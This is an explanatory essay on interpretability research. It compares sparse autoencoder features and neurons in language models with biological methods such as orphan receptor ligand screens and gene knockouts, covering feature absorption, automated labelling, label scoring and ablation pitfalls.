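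*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms the high label scores on a random version of the language model GPT-2, but the features there did not recur when researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) treat such results as part of a wider pattern in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives, including that a random network would produce it too.

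### Absorption, splitting and dictionary size

A feature can reflect something the model has learned and still not activate in every case it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

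Chanin and colleagues had trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's activity that represents starting with S. Feature 1085 pointed only slightly in that direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it contributed about the same amount of "starts with S". Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

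Absorption follows from the penalty on active features. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for starting with S and one for the word's meaning.

- **With two separate features,** each has an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- **With one combined feature** pointing halfway between the two directions, a single activation of √2 gives the same sum, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

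Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature. The "starts with S" feature must then switch off for "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice. Chanin and colleagues produced the same pattern in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

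This can make the results of a knockout experiment misleading. Ablating feature 6510 on the word "short" does nothing, because the feature is already inactive there. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter, or that a backup has taken over. A list of texts that activate the feature wouldn't reveal the problem either, because "short" would be missing from it.

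Splitting is usually easier to handle. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and treat them as a pair. But splitting raises the question of which dictionary size is correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that none is. They call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

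To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already contained much the same information. To test whether features are indivisible, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger dictionaries do not solve this problem. A small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, while a larger one might use nine features such as "blue square" so that only one needs to be active at a time. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

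*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) partly answers Leask and colleagues by checking whether each feature in a dictionary has a match in every larger dictionary tested. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6% did, compared with 59.2% in a dictionary of 512 and 48.5% in one of 32,768. This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' result, because a list can be incomplete and contain some compound features while many of its entries are stable. Researchers can apply this check to one feature at a time, but passing it doesn't prove that a feature is indivisible, since "blue square" could also recur in every larger dictionary. For dense features, researchers can also check by removing the relevant directions from the activity and retraining the SAE.

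### Returning to neurons

A neuron doesn't depend on an SAE, so two research groups that ablate the same neuron are removing the same thing. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. In 2026 several groups argued that this view of neurons was too pessimistic.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reexamines a well-known circuit in an image model. The circuit seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and it helped persuade many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks store features this way. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Neurons in recent models can take negative as well as positive values, and Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron's activation a "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of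 poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Much of the apparent mixing came from neurons whose role had expanded during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) focuses on what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in passages about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in passages about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of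 the sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to do unrelated jobs on different occasions.

SAEs also seemed to have the advantage of describing each token with only a few active parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and partly random SAEs also did well on a similar test. Tigges and colleagues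 accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and measuring how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve more parts as models grow, even if each part is readable. testingthewaters (2026) also replied, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questioning how far such findings depend on the prompts researchers use, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in untested situations.

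Neurons have also proved useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But the architecture determines what counts as a neuron, and what the model has learned need not correspond to single neurons. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact. Ablating those neurons one at a time could easily miss their combined effect.

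## Finding what activates an unknown part

The easiest thing to learn about an unknown neuron or SAE feature is usually what activates it. Pharmacologists have been looking for what activates orphan receptors since 1988, when, according to Jobe and Vijayan, they matched the first two to serotonin and dopamine. They call the method reverse pharmacology because it starts from a receptor and looks for its ligand, while earlier work mostly went from an active substance to its receptor.

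### How a ligand screen works

As in the search for orexin, researchers first insert the orphan receptor's gene into cultured cells. They can't see activation directly, so they need a readout, a measurable change that follows it. The orexin team measured a rise in calcium, but this occurs only with receptors whose signals affect calcium, and nobody knows in advance which signals an orphan receptor sends.

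Kroeze, Sassano and colleagues (2015), in *PRESTO-TANGO*, built a readout that depends less on such knowledge. It uses β-arrestin, a protein that binds to nearly all receptors of this family once they are active. They attached a transcription factor (a protein that switches on genes) to the inner end of each receptor, using a link that a specific enzyme can cut. The cells also made β-arrestin with that enzyme attached. When a ligand activates the receptor, β-arrestin binds to it, bringing the enzyme close enough to cut the link. The freed transcription factor then moves to the nucleus and switches on the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The cells keep making luciferase overnight, so even a weak initial signal becomes measurable.

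Researchers then add candidate ligands, either from a library of known substances or, as with orexin, from fractions of a tissue extract. They test each hit again at a range of concentrations and fit a curve to the results, usually the Hill equation:

R = B + (T − B) × Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

R is the response at concentration C, B is the response without any ligand, and T is the highest response the ligand can produce. The exponent n sets how steep the curve is. EC50 is the concentration at which the response is halfway between B and T. A lower EC50 means a more potent ligand.

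Suppose a candidate has an EC50 of 100 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre) and n is 1. It then produces 9% of the possible rise at 10 nM, 50% at 100 nM and 91% at 1,000 nM. If its concentration around the receptor in the body never exceeds 1 nM, it produces at most 1% of the possible rise and is probably not the ligand the receptor normally responds to. For comparison, *Discovery of Human Signaling Systems* (Foster, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) reports an average EC50 of about 1 nM for the body's known peptide ligands and about 130 nM for its other ligands.

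The equation makes the comparison look more exact than it is, because the EC50 also depends on the readout. Foster and colleagues tested the peptide neuromedin B on the orphan receptor BB3 and measured an EC50 of about 40 nM with one readout and about 400 nM with another.

A substance that never occurs in the body can also activate a receptor strongly. Pharmacologists call such a substance a surrogate ligand. When Kroeze and colleagues tested 446 approved drugs on 91 orphan and little-studied receptors, nateglinide, a diabetes drug, increased the light from cells with the orphan receptor MRGPRX4 by a factor of 45. The drug did not activate the other receptors, and two other readouts confirmed the effect. Researchers can use nateglinide to learn which signals MRGPRX4 sends. The effect may also explain why some patients develop a rash or itching, since related receptors in mice are involved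 in itch. But nateglinide can't be the reason that humans have the receptor, so MRGPRX4 was still an orphan after the experiment.

### What the screens have found

Kroeze and colleagues built 315 receptors for their system and tested the ones with known ligands. About three quarters responded. The rest, including all eight they tried from the glutamate-type family, gave no usable signal even though the right ligand was present. So when an orphan receptor doesn't respond to anything in a library, the library may lack its ligand or the readout may have missed the response.

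Their drug screen also produced many false hits. Bestatin, which blocks an unrelated enzyme, more than doubled the light at 59 of the 91 receptors, possibly because it makes luciferase last longer. Resveratrol more than halved the light at 70 of them. Bestatin would have looked like a ligand if Kroeze and colleagues had tested it on a single receptor, but testing it on many showed that its effect depended little on the receptor. *Microbiota-dependent metabolites* describes a later version of the system, PRESTO-Salsa, which gives every receptor its own genetic barcode so that researchers can test hundreds of receptors in one pool.

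Foster and colleagues put more effort into choosing the library. Cells make most peptide ligands by cutting a longer protein at recognisable places, then secrete the pieces. The team searched all human proteins for pieces that fit this pattern and that evolution had conserved, and kept the 120 most plausible. They added 43 candidates from rats and 55 known ligands, for a total of 218 peptides. They tested these on 21 orphan receptors that resembled known peptide receptors, using three readouts: β-arrestin binding, movement of the receptor from the surface into the cell, and shifts of mass inside the cell.

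All 21 orphan receptors responded in at least one assay, but Foster and colleagues counted a peptide and a receptor as a pair only if they saw activity in at least two, which left 17 peptides and five receptors. No single readout would have found all five, because the peptides for GPR55 and GPR68 had no effect on β-arrestin, while those for GPR1 affected only β-arrestin. Nine other peptides activated many cell lines, including some without an added receptor, so they probably acted on receptors the cells already had.

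A real hit may also be only part of the natural ligand. For the receptor GPR15, the screen identified an 11-amino-acid fragment with an EC50 of about 190 nM. A 57-amino-acid form of the same peptide was about 100 times as potent. Two other groups independently reported the long form while the study was under way, which makes this the best supported of the five pairings.

Many published pairings have less support. Foster and colleagues retested 14 and reproduced half of them. The failures included the peptide adropin with GPR19, galanin with GPR151, and resolvin D1, a fatty molecule that helps to end inflammation, with GPR32. The resolvin pairing had seemed fairly strong. *Formation, Signaling and Occurrence of Specialized Pro-Resolving Lipid Mediators* describes experiments in which resolvin D1 drew β-arrestin to the receptor and no longer stimulated immune cells once researchers had suppressed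 GPR32. Later reports that two related resolvins also activate GPR32 lacked a basic control, a test on cells without the added receptor.

The dispute over resolvin D1 remains open. *G protein-coupled receptors and inflammation resolution signaling networks in the heart* still lists the pairing, with an EC50 of about 0.009 nM, which would make resolvin D1 over 100 times as potent as an average peptide ligand. That figure comes from β-arrestin binding, whereas the pairings that Foster and colleagues reproduced appeared in their other two readouts, so different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Pairings with fatty ligands in particular have long been contested. *Lipid G protein-coupled receptor ligand identification using beta-arrestin PathHunter assay* (2009) retested a group of them because other laboratories had reported conflicting results or had not tried to confirm them.

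Progress has also slowed. Jobe and Vijayan report that researchers paired about ten receptors a year with ligands in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Argerich, Muñoz-Reyes and colleagues date the decline from 2006 in *Constitutively active orphan G protein-coupled receptors through the lenses of cryo-electron microscopy* (2025). Larger ligand libraries have not reversed it. In 2013 Southern's group tested about 5,300 possible natural ligands on 82 orphan receptors with a β-arrestin readout and, according to Jobe and Vijayan, proposed ligands for only one, GPR84.

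Researchers probably found ligands for the easy receptors first, and the remaining ones are hard for several reasons. The body may make the ligand only in certain cells or under unusual conditions. The receptor may need a partner protein that the cells in the dish lack. Some natural ligands may switch their receptor off, and a screen for activation would miss them.

### Receptors that are always active

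Many of the remaining orphans are constitutively active, meaning they signal strongly even when nobody adds a ligand. Argerich and colleagues describe two causes. In some receptors, part of the protein folds into the pocket where a ligand would normally bind. In GPR52, this part is a loop on the outer side, and the receptor lost about 90% of its activity when researchers replaced it. Other receptors have a separate ligand, but it is a common fat present in practically every cell, including the cells in the dish.

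In the first case, there may be no ligand to find. The Hill equation shows why a screen fails in the second case. If the cells already contain the ligand at ten times its EC50, and n is 1, the receptor is at 91% of its maximum before the experiment starts. Raising the concentration another tenfold brings the receptor to 99%. The correct ligand therefore increases the signal by less than a tenth, which is easy to mistake for noise.

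Researchers have made progress on these receptors with cryo-electron microscopy, which produces a three-dimensional image of a frozen protein. In several supposedly empty receptors, the images showed something long and thin in the binding pocket. Three teams saw such a shape in GPR3 in separate studies. They agreed that it was a fatty molecule, but one team identified it as oleic acid, another as a close relative of oleic acid, and the third as a mixture of fatty acids. GPR84 also held a fatty acid, which fits the one success of the 2013 screen.

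Searching for GPR3's ligand was also partly the wrong approach. The ligand, a fat, is always present, so it can't determine when the cell signals. Fat cells instead control GPR3 by how much of it they make, and they make more in the cold.

Structures also allow researchers to screen by computer. In docking, a program tries to fit each molecule in a virtual library into a model of the receptor's pocket and ranks the results. Researchers then test only the best ones in cells. Jobe and Vijayan give the example of GPR68, a receptor that responds to acidity. A screen in yeast had found that the sedative lorazepam strengthens this response. Researchers worked out where lorazepam probably binds, docked more than three million molecules at that site, and arrived at a more potent compound, ogerin. Lorazepam and ogerin are both surrogates. Docking tends to produce surrogates because its libraries consist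 mainly of synthetic molecules.

Programs can also learn from known ligand-receptor pairs, and Jobe and Vijayan cite accuracies of 85% or more for some of them. Those figures come mostly from receptors with known ligands, so they may not hold for orphans that resemble none of these. For constitutively active receptors, a predicted structure can at least help researchers avoid a pointless screen. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, correctly places the built-in activating parts of recently imaged receptors and predicts similar ones in GPR26 and GPR78, which nobody has yet imaged.

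### From activating text to a label

To find what activates an SAE feature, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record the feature's activation on every token, and look at the passages where it is highest. Someone then describes what these passages have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated this description step for neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. To score the explanation, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, then computed the correlation between the predicted and true values.

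*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to SAEs and found that the choice of passages strongly affects the label. When the explaining model sees only the most strongly activating passages, it tends to write a concise, specific label that fits those passages but not the weaker activations. When it sees passages from the whole range, it often writes a label so broad that the reader learns little from it. If researchers also score the label on the strongest passages, they overestimate the accuracy of the narrow label.

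Whether a feature activates also depends on the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues ran a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens from the web, cut into pieces of 256 tokens. They found that 15% of the features were never active, and 30% were active at most 200 times. When they used pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% were never active, so some features apparently need a long stretch of preceding text. With a different collection, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active, even with short pieces. A feature that seems dead may therefore respond to an input that the sample lacks, much as some yeast genes matter only when researchers expose the cells to a particular chemical.

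### Scoring a label

Predicting the activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less. In detection, a language model uses the label to pick out activating passages, as in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens activate the part, as in the tests by Heap and colleagues. A label can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing if it describes the general topic but not the specific words that activate the part. For example, "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, while a label for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88.

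Precision and recall help show what such scores leave out. A label's precision is the share of its predicted passages that actually activate the feature. Its recall is the share of all activating passages that it predicts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages. One label for it is "negative contractions", such as "can't", "won't" and "don't". These occur in 400 passages, and the feature is active in 90 of them, so the label's precision is 90/400, or about 0.23, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. A narrower label covers only "can't", which occurs in 100 passages. The feature is active in 85 of those, so precision and recall are both 0.85.

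Suppose researchers score the labels by detection on equal numbers of active and randomly chosen inactive passages. The broad label fits 90% of the active passages. It also fits 310 of the 9,900 inactive passages, so it correctly excludes about 97% of them. Its expected accuracy is the average of these two percentages, about 93%.

| Label | Passages predicted | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on a balanced test |
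|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative contractions | 400 | 90 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The word "can't" | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The balanced test gives a slightly higher score to the broad label, even though that label is wrong more than three quarters of the time on ordinary text. Most randomly chosen passages contain no negative contraction, so they are easy to reject. If the inactive passages all contained "won't" or "don't", the broad label would wrongly match all of them and its accuracy would fall to 0.45. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs can get label scores close to those of trained ones, and easy comparisons like this may be one reason.

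### Similar text that doesn't activate the feature

A precision of 0.23 could mean that the label is too broad, or that the label is right and the feature has gaps. In absorption, for example, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short". To separate the two explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In preliminary tests, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

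Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they measured had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A feature with a clear label therefore may not respond to everything the label describes.

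Some texts may have failed to activate a feature because the language model imitated the feature's examples poorly. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 texts that had failed to activate their intended feature, mixed with real activating passages and texts meant for other features. The judges did not know which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages, and they rated every text meant for another feature as unrelated or only weakly related. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

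Only 6% of clearly labelled features had such low sensitivity, but this may be an underestimate. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that need a lot of context, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAE. They acknowledge that the rest may be unusually simple. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared. More absorption in larger dictionaries would produce this pattern, but the test can't identify the cause of a particular gap.

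### Testing a label with new text

Sensitivity tests the feature, but researchers can also improve the label by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature and then trying to prove it wrong. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with several copies of GPT-5 that have different jobs. The system starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs the sentence through the model being studied, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or writes a different test if the result was puzzling. Its instructions also require at least one explanation about what should not activate the feature. If several separate explanations survive, the final label includes all of them.

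One feature in the model Qwen3-4B behaves much like the invented one above. Its standard automatic label on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, was negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 2B had a label about coordinating parts of a program that run at the same time, especially with locks. SAGE confirmed this label on code in three programming languages and found that the feature did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

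Han and colleagues scored the labels in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half the strength of the strongest known example. Predictive accuracy is the measure Bills and colleagues used, the correlation between predicted and true activations. Across four layers in each of three models, average generative accuracy was 0.30 for the standard labels and 0.59 for SAGE's, and SAGE did better at every layer. Predictive accuracy improved less, and at one layer it did not improve.

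These results rest on only ten features per layer. Generative accuracy also favours SAGE, which works by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. The metric resembles precision without recall, so a label that names one reliable trigger and omits five others can score perfectly. Several of SAGE's labels name an exact string, such as "IllegalArgument" in Java code. Those labels may be correct, but generative accuracy alone would not show whether they are too narrow. Even with the improved labels, only 23% of the sentences that should have activated a feature in one layer of Qwen3-4B did so strongly.

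### Receptors and features compared

None of these studies compares receptors with features, so the parallels here are inferences. The largest difference is the effort that testing takes. Foster and colleagues tested 21,446 combinations of a peptide and a receptor, which required three laboratory methods and a specially made library. Running a model with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens tests more than a trillion combinations of a feature and a token, and a researcher can repeat the run exactly. The SAE's encoder also gives every activation as a number, so researchers don't need a separate readout that might miss the signal. These numbers are exact, but they describe the SAE, so they leave out anything in the model that the SAE fails to capture.

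Because tests take so little effort, the main difficulty is choosing the inputs. In biology, a ligand counts as endogenous or surrogate depending on whether the body contains it. For a model, the nearest equivalent to the body's contents is the text it processes in training and use. A researcher can also build an input, for example by changing one token at a time and keeping every change that raises the activation. The result may be a string that nobody would write. Like nateglinide, such a string is useful for activating the part to see what follows, but it is poor evidence of what normally activates the part. Sentences written by SAGE fall in between, since they are ordinary English but may be rare in real use.

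The passages that activate a feature most are comparable to a very high dose of a ligand. If a feature usually has an activation of 2, and a label fits only the passages where it exceeds 20, the label describes only the feature's unusually strong activations. A researcher could check for this by measuring the label's precision and recall separately for weak, medium and strong activations. Pharmacologists similarly test a ligand over a range of concentrations before they compare its potency with its concentration in the body.

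The precaution that exposed bestatin also carries over easily to neural networks. A text that activates thousands of features is weak evidence about any one of them, and a label that fits most texts will seem to fit most features. Researchers can detect both problems by testing each label against other features as well as its own, as *SAE-Audit* did with mismatched passages.

Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, resemble constitutively active receptors. If a feature is active on half of all text, researchers can learn little about it from the few passages where its activation is highest. But they can see its activation on every token, whereas pharmacologists often could not tell that a ligand was already in the dish. They can therefore ask what raises or lowers the feature's activation instead of what switches it on.

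For some parts, the trigger may be harder to describe than the effect. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and a description of all those contexts would have to reproduce much of the computation the model uses to predict them. The feature's label, based on the activating text, scored only 0.6 on detection. Its effect can be described in a few words, but nobody could have seen it without changing the feature's activation and watching the output.

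## Removing a part to see what changes

The most direct way to learn what a part contributes is to remove it and compare the result with an intact copy. In a knockout experiment, biologists compare organisms that ideally differ in a single gene. If a trait also differs, the organism needs that gene for the normal form of the trait, at least under the conditions of the experiment. Knocking out the orexin gene in mice showed that they need orexin to stay awake normally, but it didn't show how orexin keeps them awake.

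A knockout that has no observed effect is harder to interpret. The gene may have no role, but it may also have a backup, matter only under conditions nobody tried, or affect a trait nobody measured.

### Yeast deletions under many conditions

More than two decades ago, a consortium of laboratories replaced each predicted gene in budding yeast, one per strain, with an antibiotic resistance gene. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that about 5,000 of the strains survived and about 1,000 genes proved essential. By 2017, 76% of the 146,128 phenotype records in the main yeast database came from this collection of strains, according to *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections*.

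About 80% of gene deletions in yeast have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in rich medium, which supplies most of what a cell needs. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) ran 1,144 assays to measure how well the deletion strains grew when exposed to different chemicals and stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition, so a biologist who had tested only rich medium would have wrongly concluded that yeast doesn't need most of its genes.

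The 97% figure depends on how strict each assay is, because more assays produce more false hits. If each assay wrongly reported an effect once in 1,000 tests, a harmless deletion would still have a 68% chance of at least one hit in 1,144 assays. Growth is also only one trait, and *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes deletions that alter the cell's metabolism without changing its growth.

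### A screen of 260 unknown fly genes

In *Functional unknomics* (2023), Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues tested 260 fly genes that have human counterparts but that biologists knew almost nothing about. They used RNA interference, which makes cells destroy many of a gene's RNA copies before using them to make protein. Some protein usually remains, so this is a knockdown rather than a knockout. For 62 of the genes, a knockdown throughout the body killed all or nearly all the flies before adulthood.

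The team ran seven tests on the other 198 genes: male fertility, female fertility, wing growth, clumping of a misfolded protein, climbing speed, survival under starvation, and survival under chemical stress. They found effects for another 59 genes. That leaves 139, more than half of the original 260, with no detected effect.

In some lines, the method itself harmed the flies. Rocha and colleagues started with 358 fly lines, and in 162 of them the knockdown seemed to be lethal or nearly so. Other researchers then reported that some lines from the same collection carried the inserted DNA at a place in the genome where it harmed the flies, whatever gene it targeted. The team found and discarded 98 such lines, all but one of which had looked lethal. Later they retested seven of their hits by disrupting the genes themselves, and confirmed four. Flies without two genes that had seemed necessary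 for fertility reproduced normally.

One retested gene, CG11103, shows how much a specific phenotype can reveal about a gene's function. Knocking it down had enlarged part of the wing, a vague clue because many processes affect growth. When the team disabled the gene completely, females laid eggs whose embryos developed too much nervous tissue and too little skin. Biologists recognise this as a sign of faulty Notch signalling, a well-studied system through which neighbouring cells influence each other's development. The result placed the gene in a known pathway, although its exact role there is still unclear.

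A gene's function is also not simply the opposite of what happens without it. Flies without amino acids in their food lived longer when Rocha and colleagues knocked down any one of eight genes, but this does not mean that the genes exist to shorten a starving fly's life. Five of them have relatives in other species that seem to help cells sort and recycle material. The researchers suggest that disrupting this process may change how a cell digests its own parts or responds to growth signals.

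### A minimal cell with unexplained genes

Even when a cell dies without a gene, the gene's role can remain unknown. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute found this when they built JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with as few genes as they could manage. They started with a version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* that had 901 genes and used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome and disable the genes they land in.

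In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) classified 240 genes as essential because they found almost no surviving cells with insertions in them. They called another 229 genes quasi-essential because cells with insertions in these genes survived at first but grew more slowly and largely disappeared over more than 40 generations. The team's first design had failed because it was based on data that did not separate quasi-essential genes from the 432 that the cell could easily spare.

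The final cell has 473 genes and divides about every three hours, compared with every hour for the original. Hutchison and colleagues could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes. They could describe 84 of these in general terms, such as the type of reaction involved, and had no functional information about the other 65. They had good evidence that the cell needs nearly all of the 149 to live or to grow well, but little idea what these genes did.

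Later progress has relied partly on comparing proteins. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequences and predicted shapes of the 56 proteins that still had no assigned function with those of known proteins, and predicted a molecular function for about a quarter of the 56. One essential protein resembles transporters that carry sugars, or building blocks of DNA and RNA, into *E. coli*. Biologists had not identified the minimal cell's transporters for some of these substances, so they can now test whether this protein carries any of them.

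### How to ablate a feature

Zero, mean and resampled ablation all replace an SAE feature's activation f with another value, c. The model then continues from the altered activity x′ instead of x:

x′ = x − (f − c)d

As before, d is the feature's direction. The table compares an invented feature that is rarely active with an invented neuron whose activation is always between 9 and 11.

| Type of ablation | Replacement value c | Rare feature, with f = 5 on this token | Neuron, with f = 10.4 on this token |
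|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | Average activation over many tokens | 0.001 | 10 |
| Resampled | Activation on a token from another text | Almost always 0 | Between 9 and 11 |

Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so the three methods usually give nearly the same result for them. The results can differ greatly for dense features, neurons and attention heads.

A researcher also has to decide what to do with the SAE's error, the part of the activity that its reconstruction x̂ misses. Subtracting fd from x keeps the error in place. Subtracting fd from x̂ leaves it out. Both methods are valid if the comparison run treats the error in the same way. If M(x) is a measure of the model's output when it continues from x, such as the loss, the two valid comparisons for zero ablation are:

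effect with the error kept = M(x − fd) − M(x)

effect within the reconstruction = M(x̂ − fd) − M(x̂)

The mistake is to compare M(x̂ − fd) with M(x):

M(x̂ − fd) − M(x) = [M(x̂ − fd) − M(x̂)] + [M(x̂) − M(x)]

The last bracket is the increase in loss from using the reconstruction at all. Suppose it is 0.2 nats (a standard unit of loss) and removing the feature adds another 0.01. The mixed comparison then gives 0.21, about 20 times the feature's own effect. Removing even an inactive feature would seem to raise the loss by 0.2 nats.

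Each valid comparison has a drawback. If the error contains part of the concept that the feature represents, keeping the error leaves that part in place after the ablation. Working within the reconstruction avoids this, but the result then applies to a slightly damaged model.

### States the model never visits

A common objection to ablation is that it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may come from the strange state rather than from the loss of information. The neuron in the table carries little information, since its activation hardly varies, but later layers were trained with that activation near 10. Setting it to zero could disrupt them badly.

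Mean ablation solves the problem for this neuron but not for every component. If an activation is always either −1 or 1, its average could be 0, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a value the component does take, but possibly in the wrong setting, such as a value from an English passage inserted into a French one.

The objection that ablation puts the model in an unfamiliar state is weaker for most SAE features, because they are usually zero. But when a researcher ablates a feature for Paris in a passage about Paris, all the related features stay active, and that combination may still be new to the model. Ablation also differs from a gene knockout in that a knockout mouse develops without the gene, whereas ablation removes a part from a model that has learned to work with it.

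As with the discarded fly lines, the procedure might do the same harm whatever its target. A researcher can check this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as fd. If that does as much damage as subtracting fd, the ablation is poor evidence about the feature.

### Testing a feature where it is active

Averaging over ordinary text can hide a large effect. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 100,000, and ablating it raises the loss there by 2 nats. An increase of 2 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 7.4, for example from 0.60 to 0.08. Across all tokens, the average change is tiny:

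2 × 1/100,000 = 0.00002 nats

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2 nats. Its average effect is 0.00002 nats per token. A feature that is active on one token in ten, and whose removal raises the loss by only 0.001 nats each time, has an average effect five times as large. A random sample of 10,000 tokens also has about a 90% chance of missing the rare feature entirely. Zero ablation would then change nothing, because it subtracts the feature's contribution, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. Such a test is like growing yeast deletion strains only in rich medium, which can miss genes that matter only in other conditions. But a researcher can look up the tokens on which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is active and test it there, whereas yeast biologists had to search for the right conditions.

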